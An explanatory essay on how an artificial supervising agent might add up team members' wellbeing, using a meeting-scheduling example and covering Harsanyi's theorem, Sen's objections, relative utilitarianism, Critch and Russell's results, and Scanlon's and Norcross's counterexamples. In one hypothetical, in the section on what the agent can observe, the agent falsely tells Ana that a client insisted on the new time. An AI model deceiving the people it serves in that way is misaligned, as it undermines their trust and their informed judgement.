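# How an artificial agent should add up individual wellbeing when it decides for a team

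## What does it mean to add up the wellbeing of a team?

In ethics and welfare economics, aggregation means combining judgements of how well each person fares into one overall judgement about the group. The simplest method is addition. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best option is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so an artificial agent that follows it can settle a conflict within a team by adding up the members' wellbeing under each option and choosing the option with the highest total.

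In this example, an agent sets the time of a weekly meeting for ten people, each of whom now has a wellbeing of 10. Nine would like a later slot, but the tenth, Ana, works from another time zone. In the small-loss version, the later slot runs into her dinner and her wellbeing drops to 9. In the large-loss version, she lives further away, the slot falls at three in the morning, and her wellbeing drops to 4. In both versions, each of the others rises to 11.

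| | Meeting stays | Meeting moves, small cost | Meeting moves, large cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Each of the other nine | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Sum | 100 | 108 | 103 |

A total utilitarian moves the meeting in both cases, because nine gains of 1 add up to more than a loss of 1 or 6. They would outweigh any loss to Ana smaller than 9, and in a bigger team that limit would be higher. The philosophical dispute is mostly about the case where Ana's loss is large.

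The agent in the example is a supervising agent, meaning an artificial agent whose choices distribute tasks, time, resources or risks among the members of a group. Labour researchers call much the same thing algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as software that wholly or partly takes over work that human managers used to do. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* draws on a survey of employers in six countries and found that such tools were already widely used in most of them. A review of the economics literature, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), treats generative AI systems that assign tasks and coordinate the members of a team as a special case, and these are the closest match to Ana's scheduler.

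On Indian gig platforms, algorithms allocate work and drive pay. One person interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) said workers there often complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay than experienced workers. An order that goes to one rider does not go to another, so each allocation is a small version of Ana's problem. Algorithms also manage warehouse workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) uses "algorithmic management" for software that directs, evaluates and disciplines workers as well as monitoring them.

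### What the numbers stand for

Wellbeing is how well a person's life or situation goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, though whether it is good for the donor is an open question. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also distinguishes wellbeing from things like wealth, which are valuable only as a means to something else. So Ana's 10 does not stand for her salary, her merit or her usefulness to the project.

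Wellbeing can be negative, and philosophers assess it either over a whole life or at a particular time. The meeting numbers make most sense as a measure of how an ordinary week goes for each person. The 108 at the foot of the table is the sum of those numbers and does not measure anyone's week. Some philosophers ask whether a group can have wellbeing of its own, but a total utilitarian doesn't need this idea and uses the sum only to rank the options.

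Philosophers have long disagreed about what wellbeing is. The usual classification of their views comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984). Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or developing one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them.

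The three accounts will mostly agree that the night meeting is bad for Ana, since it makes her miserable, it is not what she wants, and it harms her health and family life. But suppose that after three months she no longer minds it. A hedonist who finds her as cheerful as before puts her back near 10. An objective list theorist who counts the lost evenings with friends may leave her at 4 or 5, so the agent's sum depends on which account was used to fill in the table.

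### What the agent can observe

An agent usually has to infer people's wellbeing from a record of their choices, their answers to a satisfaction survey, and the work they turned in. All of these are evidence about wellbeing, but any of them can be misleading.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences that choices could reveal, because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when comparing one person's with another's. An agent that polls the team on meeting times treats wellbeing the same way. But a vote can reflect something other than the voter's own good. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. Parfit got what he wanted, yet it is hard to believe that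 his own life went better as a result. Similarly, a colleague who votes for the late slot purely out of sympathy for the commuters may be no better off if it is chosen.

Parfit's addiction case is a more serious objection, because the desires in it concern the person's own life. Someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you satisfy it at once. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the injections would do you a great deal of good. Parfit finds this implausible. He thinks a desire theory does better if it counts only preferences about one's life, or a long stretch of it, as a whole. Here that means the preference not to be an addict, and a scheduling poll does not collect preferences of that kind.

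Another weakness of reported satisfaction is that people can report only on what they know. Suppose the agent falsely tells Ana that a client insisted on the new time, and she reports no drop in satisfaction. Parfit considers a person who strongly wants not to be deceived and wrongly believes that nobody is deceiving him. He is worse off on a desire theory that covers all his preferences about his own life, though he will never find out, but nothing bad has happened to him on a theory that covers only his states of mind. Whether the survey missed something about Ana therefore depends on the account of wellbeing behind it. Defining wellbeing as satisfaction with one's life may not settle the question. The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* argues that this view is indistinguishable from a desire theory about life as a whole. If so, it inherits that theory's problems.

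Output is the easiest of the three to log and probably the furthest from wellbeing. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) estimated how personnel practices affect gig workers' wellbeing and performance through the unwritten, two-sided relationship that workers feel they have with the company. The effect on wellbeing was positive and stayed much the same at every level of algorithmic control. The effect on performance was U-shaped. It was weakest at moderate levels of control, which workers found hard to interpret, and stronger where control was low or where it was high with clear, correctable rules. An agent that tracked only performance would therefore miss that the effect on wellbeing held steady. The paper recommends longitudinal or experimental follow-up, so these causal effects are not settled, but the results don't support inferring wellbeing from performance or the reverse.

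A real design shows how the quantities get mixed. Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, describe software that allots error-checking tasks to financial analysts; their basic test has 65 tasks and ten analysts. For each analyst the program computes

- the probability of finishing the allotted tasks in the hours available, with extra weight on the urgent ones;
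- the average probability that a task will turn up a real error, because false alarms are dull work;
- the average of the analyst's own ratings for those types of task.

It then multiplies these into what the paper calls the analyst's individual utility. An analyst with a 0.4 chance of finishing, a real-error average of 0.5 and a rating of 0.8 scores 0.16. If she is given tasks that she likes half as much but is twice as likely to finish, she still scores 0.16. Duckworth and colleagues include the chance of finishing because an analyst who finishes on time avoids overtime. But that chance is also their measure of what the business wants, so a higher score need not mean that the analyst had a better week. Anyone who reads "utility" in such a system's documentation has to check which factors it includes.

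### Levels, gains and claims

From here on, suppose that the agent has the right numbers. Ana's *level* under an option is how well off she will be if the agent chooses it, and a *gain* is the difference between two levels, with a loss as a negative gain. Write $W_i(x)$ for person $i$'s level under option $x$. Total utilitarianism, in the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ when

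$$\sum_i W_i(x) \ge \sum_i W_i(y).$$

Subtract the right-hand side from the left and the condition becomes

$$\sum_i \big[W_i(x) - W_i(y)\big] \ge 0.$$

When both options involve the same ten people, only the gains and losses matter. If Ana had started at 7 and fallen to 1, the move would still have raised the team's total by 3 points. The agent needs to know how the size of one person's loss compares with the size of another's gain, but not who is badly off. This is an interpersonal comparison, and the example stipulates that a point lost by Ana is the same size as a point gained by a colleague.

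A *welfare function* is a rule that turns a list of individual levels into one number or ranking. (The encyclopedia uses that name for a single person's levels and calls the rule a "social welfare functional".) The sum is one such rule. Another, maximin, ranks options by the lowest number alone, and it would keep the meeting where it is in both versions, since 10 is higher than both 9 and 4. Duckworth and colleagues multiply their analysts' scores instead of adding them. The levels alone do not determine which rule to use, so the choice needs a separate argument.

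No such choice is needed when one option is a *Pareto improvement* on the other, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the agent found a slot that lifted the nine to 11 and left Ana at 10, it could move the meeting without weighing one person's wellbeing against another's. Neither version of the example includes such a slot. Sometimes an agent can create a Pareto improvement by combining changes. If Ana may skip every second meeting and read the notes, and this brings her back to 10 while her colleagues stay above 10, then moving the meeting and excusing her from half of them is a Pareto improvement on the old arrangement. Where no such combination exists, the Pareto test ranks neither option above the other. Most scheduling conflicts that reach an agent are presumably of this kind, because people settle the easy ones themselves.

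We can also describe this conflict in terms of people's *claims*. A claim is a person's moral demand to be helped or spared, and the more the person stands to gain or lose, the stronger the claim. In the small-cost version, all ten claims are equally strong, with nine for the move and one against, so the sum agrees with a headcount. In the large-cost version, Ana's claim is six times as strong as any claim on the other side. The move wins only because the agent adds the nine weaker claims together, and critics of aggregation ask what justifies adding them.

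### Better outcomes, right actions and authority

Suppose everyone on the team accepts the sum as the correct measure, so that an outcome with a total of 103 is better than one with 100. It doesn't yet follow that the agent ought to move the meeting. Utilitarians draw that conclusion by adding the premise that the only moral requirement is to make total wellbeing as great as possible. Someone who rejects this premise can agree that moving the meeting raises the total and still think the agent ought not to move it, perhaps because it promised Ana that hour when she joined.

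The agent's authority to impose anything is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so one can be sure what would be good for people and still hold that nobody may interfere with how they live. The economist Amartya Sen formalized this idea by proposing that each individual has a personal sphere in which that individual's preference alone should decide. The usual example, whether to sleep on one's left side or one's right, is fairly close to Ana's case at three in the morning.

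Sen also showed that such spheres are hard to fit into any ranking of outcomes, even one that only has to respect unanimous preferences. In his story two men, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that Lewd does. If each man decides about his own reading, "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", which ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the ranking runs in a circle. Sen proved that no rule that accepts every possible set of preferences can follow unanimous preferences, give at least two people a protected choice each, and always avoid such circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes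 that several critics reply that Sen's condition is a poor formal model of a right. If they are right, that is a further reason not to expect to get an answer about authority from a ranking of outcomes, however good.

Existing systems differ widely in how much authority they have. The program of Duckworth and colleagues only makes recommendations. It warns the manager when the workload looks too heavy for the hours available, and the manager reviews and amends its allocation before any analyst sees it. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* lists the automatic implementation of decisions, and dealings with a system instead of a person, among the defining features of algorithmic management on gig platforms. A manager using Duckworth's program could refuse the calculation about Ana, whereas on a gig platform the same calculation would take effect at once.

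## Why would an agent add gains and losses, and when does the sum mean anything?

Jeremy Bentham, who popularized utilitarianism, told his readers to sum up an act's good and bad tendencies for each person. He gave no reason for summing in particular, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, and John Stuart Mill offered little more. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises about risk and unanimity that don't mention adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call his argument "a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory" of the last century. If the argument works, an agent that moves Ana's meeting has a reason for adding that does not presuppose utilitarianism.

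### Harsanyi's theorem

Risk comes in because the agent rarely knows how a decision will turn out. A late slot gives Ana some chance of a bad night and some chance of getting used to it. A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to rank prospects. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
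- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, mixing the same chance of some R into both doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q, and some other gamble between them is worse than Q.

If a person's ranking satisfies these axioms, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person ranks prospects by the expected value of these numbers. The numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities.

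Suppose an agent assigns tasks, and Ana likes code review most, being on call least, and writing documentation somewhere in between. We can set the utility of code review to 1 and of being on call to 0, and then find the gamble between those two that Ana considers exactly as good as being sure of getting documentation. If it is a 60% chance of code review and a 40% chance of being on call, documentation has a utility of 0.6. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the zero and the degree of a temperature scale, and any other starting point and unit would predict the same choices.

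Harsanyi applied the axioms twice, to each individual's ranking and to the social ranking, which orders prospects as better or worse overall. He connected the two with a Pareto condition. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that there are positive weights $a_i$ such that the social ranking goes by the expected value of

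$$U(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x),$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s VNM utility. Harsanyi's original condition was weaker, and he noted that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate.

Two people are enough to show why this happens. The proof is Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's, with tasks instead of fruit. Ana's colleague Ben also likes code review most and being on call least, and his utility for documentation is 0.5. The agent tosses a fair coin and follows one of two plans.

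| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched plan | Both write documentation | Both are on call |
| Crossed plan | Ana writes documentation, Ben is on call | Ana is on call, Ben writes documentation |

Under either plan, Ana and Ben each have an even chance of documentation and an even chance of being on call. Neither has reason to prefer one plan, so by the Pareto condition the plans are equally good overall.

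Now put numbers on the social ranking, with 1 for both people reviewing code and 0 for both being on call. The matched plan is worth half the value of "both write documentation", since its other half is worth 0. For the crossed plan we need the value of "Ana writes documentation, Ben is on call". Ana finds documentation exactly as good as a 60% chance of code review, and Ben is on call whichever she gets, so the Pareto condition lets us swap one for the other. If $w$ is the social value of Ana reviewing code while Ben is on call, the outcome is worth $0.6w$. By the same reasoning the reverse outcome is worth $0.5v$, where $v$ is the social value of Ben reviewing code while Ana is on call. The plans are equally good, so

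$$\tfrac12\,U(\text{both write documentation}) = \tfrac12(0.6w) + \tfrac12(0.5v),$$

and the value of both writing documentation is $0.6w + 0.5v$. This is a weighted sum of their utilities, with $w$ and $v$ as the weights. The proof assumes that the agent can combine any task for Ana with any task for Ben. Harsanyi's own proof needed the same assumption, which he didn't state until 1992. Other proofs do without it, but then more than one set of weights may fit.

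Expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, and the Pareto condition extends that summing to people. The conclusion can be challenged at the step where the two plans are judged equally good. The matched plan always treats Ana and Ben alike, while the crossed plan always leaves one of them on call alone. If inequality is bad in itself, the matched plan is better, even though neither Ana nor Ben would care which plan the agent followed. Greaves counts this as a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for prospects. The independence axiom also has critics, most famously Peter Diamond, who objected that it cannot account for the fairness of a lottery.

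*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a social ranking that violates the Pareto condition only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. Requiring complete preferences is also a strong demand, since people may have no settled view about some pairs of options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) is part of a line of work on combining such incomplete preferences.

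Harsanyi doubted that people always obey the axioms, and gave a "love of danger" as one reason they might not. He therefore relied on the preferences they would have if they had perfect information and reasoned with perfect logic and care. This is a serious gap for a supervising agent, because the theorem then applies to a corrected version of the team's preferences, not the ones the agent can observe.

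### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had published a second argument in 1953, in which he imagined an observer who chooses for a society and has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. The observer would then have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In the meeting example, this means a one-in-ten chance of living in Ana's time zone and minding the night call as much as she does. A rational observer maximizes expected utility, which here is the average of the ten utilities.

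If we use the wellbeing levels as utilities, keeping the meeting where it is gives the observer 10 for certain. Moving it gives an expected 10.8 in the small-loss version and 10.3 in the large-loss version, so the observer moves it in both. Because every option has the same ten people, the average and the sum rank the options the same way.

Each person now has the same weight, because the observer has the same chance of being each of them. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi as holding that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates". That is true only if we accept the large ethical premise that morality amounts to what such an observer would choose. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, and he concluded that they would consider only the worst position. Greaves points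 out that Rawls gave up standard decision theory to reach this conclusion. Harsanyi's observer also has to compare life as Ana with life as Ben on a single scale, but the argument includes no method for doing so.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

In both arguments, the quantity added up is VNM utility, which comes from preferences over gambles, but a utilitarian wants to add up wellbeing. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had done nothing to show that the two are the same, and concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

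Suppose that everyone in the meeting example has the same utility function, and that it rises with wellbeing but not necessarily in a straight line. This table gives the team's total utility for three such functions.

| Utility equals | Meeting stays | Meeting moves, small cost | Meeting moves, large cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| wellbeing | 100 | 108 | 103 |
| square root of wellbeing | 31.62 | 32.85 | 31.85 |
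| logarithm of wellbeing | 23.03 | 23.78 | 22.97 |

Every row is consistent with Harsanyi's premises. The logarithm describes people who are cautious with their own wellbeing. They would choose a certain week at 9 over an even chance of 5 or 15, though the gamble averages 10. If Ana and her colleagues are like that, then by Harsanyi's theorem, the agent should add up the logarithms of their wellbeing, and in the large-cost version the meeting stays. This is a form of prioritarianism, the view that the same gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

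The economist John Weymark made a related argument. The axioms are about rankings, and many sets of numbers can represent the same ranking. If we replace everyone's VNM utilities with their exponentials, the new numbers still rank the outcomes correctly for each person. The social ranking doesn't change either, but we can no longer get it by summing people's numbers. On Weymark's view, the additive form therefore comes from how we chose to represent the preferences, and we shouldn't give it ethical significance.

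Harsanyi replied impatiently that Sen was willing to choose policies by a weighted sum of VNM utilities and merely refused to call those utilities welfare, a refusal he described as a "camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that Harsanyi had missed the point, and the bottom row of the table supports her. Someone who adds up logarithms and someone who adds up wellbeing disagree there about whether Ana should be awake at three in the morning, so their disagreement isn't about words.

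One way to close the gap is to accept what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected wellbeing is at least as great. Utility then rises in a straight line with wellbeing, and the top row of the table is the right one. But the hypothesis also implies that betting all your wellbeing on a fair double-or-quits gamble is no worse for you than keeping what you have, and Broome admits that it looks implausible at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support. If the social ranking is impartial between people, Harsanyi's premises imply that everyone has the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality is the natural attitude to single out because it is symmetrical. This seems to me weak support for so demanding a premise, since one could as easily conclude that something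 is wrong with premises that make everyone equally cautious.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by arguing that "wellbeing" was indeterminate before decision theory, just as "twice as big" is indeterminate for boxes until we specify side length or volume. Everyone could agree that one life was better than another, but nothing fixed what it meant for one difference in wellbeing to be twice as large as another. VNM utility is one way to fix that meaning, and on that reading Harsanyi's conclusion is utilitarian.

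Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several rival ways to measure wellbeing. One gives a state half the value of a good state if two years in it are as good as one year in the good state, which assumes that wellbeing adds up over time. Greaves regards the choice between such measures as a matter of semantics. Even if she is right, whoever builds the agent still has to choose one. On the VNM reading, the 4, 10 and 11 in the meeting example have to come from the team's attitudes to gambles, which a satisfaction survey doesn't measure.

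Sen objected that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) supply one in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of some measure of wellbeing, and they assume only that the measure ranks outcomes for each person as that person's own preferences do. They also suppose that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to gambles without violating the expected-utility axioms or the Pareto condition. They prove that, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, the measure must be a VNM utility for each person. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted sum of the same quantities.

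The argument depends mostly on the supposition about gambles. If people's VNM utilities are the logarithms of their wellbeing, no such extension exists, and a utilitarian who adds up raw wellbeing has to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions, while a prioritarian who adds up the logarithms can keep them all. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen, not to have shown that utilitarianism is true.

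Even if Sen is right, the theorem constrains the agent. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, it ties the right attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one life. A designer who accepts the premises cannot treat Ana's caution about risks to her own wellbeing as sensible and also have the agent add up the team's wellbeing with every point counting equally.

### The weights and the comparison between people

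Suppose we set that dispute aside and treat the levels in the meeting example as VNM utilities. The unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so Ana's numbers would describe her preferences just as well if they were all doubled. Her loss in the large-cost version would then be 12, against a total gain of 9 for her colleagues, and the meeting would stay. Doubling her numbers has the same effect as giving her a weight of 2, and any weight above 1.5 would give the same result. The theorem guarantees that some set of weights fits the social ranking, but it doesn't determine which social ranking the agent should have.

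Greaves accepts this criticism and says that Harsanyi established at most *weighted* utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede the same about their own result. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), a version of the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the utility scale has independent meaning.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Ana at 4 and Ben at 11 is then as good as Ana at 11 and Ben at 4, so the agent must use the same utility function for both people. But the principle only makes sense if Ana's 4 and Ben's 4 are the same level, which is an interpersonal comparison.

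The sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, but not their levels of wellbeing, and either kind of comparison could be possible without the other. Many economists reject both kinds when they involve amounts of utility. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them, using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness as a common unit. On that measure, a person who notices finer differences gains more from the same improvement. If Ana could tell apart more grades of tiredness than Ben, the same lost night would count as a greater loss for her.

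Harsanyi thought that we make these comparisons by ordinary inductive reasoning. If two people do not differ in any way we can observe, we have no grounds to assume that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same things. The same is true, though less obviously, if they differ in some way that nothing connects to their capacity for satisfaction. By this standard, an agent may treat a night call as worse for Ana than an afternoon call is for Ben because it knows their time zones, but it may not assume that she suffers more from it than another colleague in her city would.

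Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts his premises acts as if they compared people's utilities, even if they think such comparisons are meaningless. In the same way, someone who bets consistently acts as if they assigned probabilities, whether or not they have any in mind. This can't show that the comparisons are accurate, but a designer can't avoid them by leaving the weights at their default values. An agent that adds up ten satisfaction scores already treats a point on Ana's form as equal to a point on Ben's.

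### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A common fix is to put everyone on a scale with the same endpoints. Each person's worst option gets 0, their best gets 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{W_i(x) - \min_y W_i(y)}{\max_y W_i(y) - \min_y W_i(y)}.$$

The agent then adds up the scaled numbers, a rule economists call relative utilitarianism. Scaling removes the arbitrary zero and unit, so doubling all of Ana's numbers no longer changes the result. The rule also has some appeal on fairness grounds, because nobody gets a bigger say by having stronger feelings about everything.

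Now suppose the late slot takes Ana even lower, from 10 to 0.5, while each of the other nine still goes from 10 to 11.

| | Ana | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting stays, raw | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Meeting moves, raw | 0.5 | 11 | 99.5 |
| Meeting stays, scaled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Meeting moves, scaled | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The raw sum favors leaving the meeting where it is, by half a point, while the scaled sum favors moving it, by 9 to 1. With only two options, scaling puts one at 0 and the other at 1 for everyone who isn't indifferent, so every gain or loss counts as exactly 1 and the rule becomes a majority vote. Ana's loss of 9.5 counts the same as one colleague's gain of 1, and would still do so if it were a hundred times larger.

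More options bring back some information about strength of preference, because a person can now place an option at 0.9 or 0.1, but the result then depends on what else is on the list. If we add a Sunday slot that everyone hates, it would leave Ana with a wellbeing of 0.5 and each of the others with 1. For the nine others, the scale now runs from 1 to 11, so staying at the current time scores 0.9 and moving to the late slot scores 1. Ana's scores for those two options are still 1 and 0. The totals are 9.1 for staying and 9 for moving, so the meeting stays. Adding an option that nobody would pick has reversed the decision. Whoever draws up the list can exploit this, and team members who fill in their own ratings can exaggerate them.

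The agent could instead use fixed endpoints, such as the worst and best week each person could realistically have. If those are 0 and 20 for everyone, scaling divides every number by 20 and leaves the raw ranking unchanged. The scaling no longer depends on the list of options, but the designer has to assume that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. That is again an interpersonal comparison, and it may be false for someone who takes most things calmly.

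### When people disagree about the facts

The proof with the coin worked because Ana and Ben agreed that the coin was fair. If Ben alone thought it favoured tails, he would prefer the crossed plan, which gives him documentation on tails. Ana would still be indifferent, since she gets the same task under both plans however the coin lands. The Pareto condition would then rank the crossed plan above the matched one, and the proof would fail. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's preferences rest on their own subjective probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out the consequences for an artificial agent, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a later version of the same result.

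In one example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to splitting.

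No robot with fixed weights can follow this plan. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving Alice the whole cake is worth $30r$, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$. None of these values depends on the colour, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. It splits the cake when $r$ is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the person with the larger weight, whatever the colour. Critch and Russell also check the ties and find that, with any fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than 27.

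They then prove what a Pareto-optimal policy has to do, meaning one that nobody could improve for one person without making it worse for another, by their own beliefs. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot P_i(\text{observations so far}) \cdot E_i[u_i],$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s starting weight, $P_i$ is the probability that $i$'s beliefs gave to what the agent has seen, given its actions, and $E_i$ is an expectation by $i$'s own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The whole cake for Alice is then worth 13.5, against 10 for splitting it, so she gets all of it. If the two of them had shared the same beliefs, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would have come back as a special case.

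Critch compares this to settling a bet. One application Critch and Russell suggest is office assistant software that a team controls jointly. If Ben's forecasts about the project keep coming true, the assistant relies on them more, which seems right. Oddly, it also gives more weight to Ben's *interests* when it assigns the night calls. Critch grants that this is a little counterintuitive but says Pareto optimality requires it.

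It could equally be a reason to doubt the Pareto condition when people disagree about facts. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but whatever the colour, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total. They agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference as their tastes. On that view, the agent should judge everyone's prospects by the best single set of probabilities it has, and the theorem applies again.

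Critch's result also doesn't determine the starting weights. He notes that even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal. He assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own in response, and he warns that people may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs and utilities. An agent that scores every slot with a single forecast can keep its weights fixed, but it will sometimes turn down an arrangement that Ana and Ben, each confident of being right, would both have preferred.

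## When does adding up seem to give the wrong answer?

Harsanyi argued for the sum from general premises. Most critics start with a case where the sum leads to a conclusion that few people can accept, and infer that something in the reasoning behind it must be false. The best-known counterexamples come from T. M. Scanlon, Alastair Norcross, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robert Nozick, and each takes a different property of addition to an extreme.

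### Jones in the transmitter room

Scanlon's case appears in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In a television station's transmitter room, a piece of equipment has come down on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match is on air with an hour still to run. His injury won't get any worse if he waits. Should we rescue him now or after the match, and does it matter whether one million or a hundred million people are watching? (With an hour left it ought to be half-time, and we could free Jones during the break without anyone missing a minute. That would be a Pareto improvement, so the example has to assume that play is going on.)

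Scanlon thinks it is obvious that we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. A total utilitarian can't agree, because if an hour of shocks is a million times as bad for Jones as missing fifteen minutes is for a viewer, waiting gives the higher total wellbeing once more than a million people are watching. The case is an objection to what van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, calls pure aggregation, the view that we may add up claims no matter how weak they are.

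On Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only because of its effects on single individuals. The viewers can't pool their complaints, so Jones, who has the most at stake, should be rescued however many viewers there are. As van Gils explains, this goes too far. Suppose that turning off the transmitter gives every viewer a painful shock, slightly weaker than the ones Jones is getting. Jones still has the strongest single complaint, but few people would shock a hundred million others almost as badly to spare him. Scanlon saw this problem and suggested that numbers might matter when harms are similarly serious, which is the idea behind limited aggregation. So even if he is right about Jones, the case counts only against adding up claims that are trivial compared with the one they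 oppose.

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that the verdict about Jones matches common moral conviction. One of his readers pointed out that Jones suffers a harm, while the viewers only miss a benefit. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, because serious injury cuts people off from so many of their aims. If so, we could side with Jones without objecting to addition.

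The meeting example has the same complication, since Ana loses something she already has and her colleagues gain something new. The complication disappears if the meeting already takes place at three in the morning her time and the agent is considering an earlier slot. Moving it would raise Ana from 4 to 10 and lower each of the others from 11 to 10. Total wellbeing is 103 if the meeting stays where it is and 100 if it moves, so anyone who still thinks Ana should get the earlier slot is objecting to the addition itself.

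### Headaches and dust specks

A vast number of people have a mild headache that will last another hour unless somebody kills one innocent person. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses this case to test consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by how good their outcomes are. If a death has badness $D$ and a headache has badness $h$, any number of headaches above $D/h$ outweighs the death, however small $h$ is, as long as it is more than zero. A consequentialist who adds up harms therefore has to accept that for some finite number of headaches, it is permissible to kill the innocent person. Norcross calls this claim "life for headaches".

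Many people think that killing is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome, so Norcross also gives a version without killing. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of hour-long headaches in the next town. On his way to the train, he passes a baby drowning in a pond. He could easily save her, but then he would miss the train and the whole town would have headaches. Leaving the baby to drown seems about as bad as the killing did, so people must mostly be objecting to trading a life for the relief of headaches.

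In 2007, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a version with a smaller harm and many more people. He asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people each to get a dust speck in the eye, which they barely notice before blinking it away. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. $3^{3^3}$ is already 7,625,597,484,987, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below.

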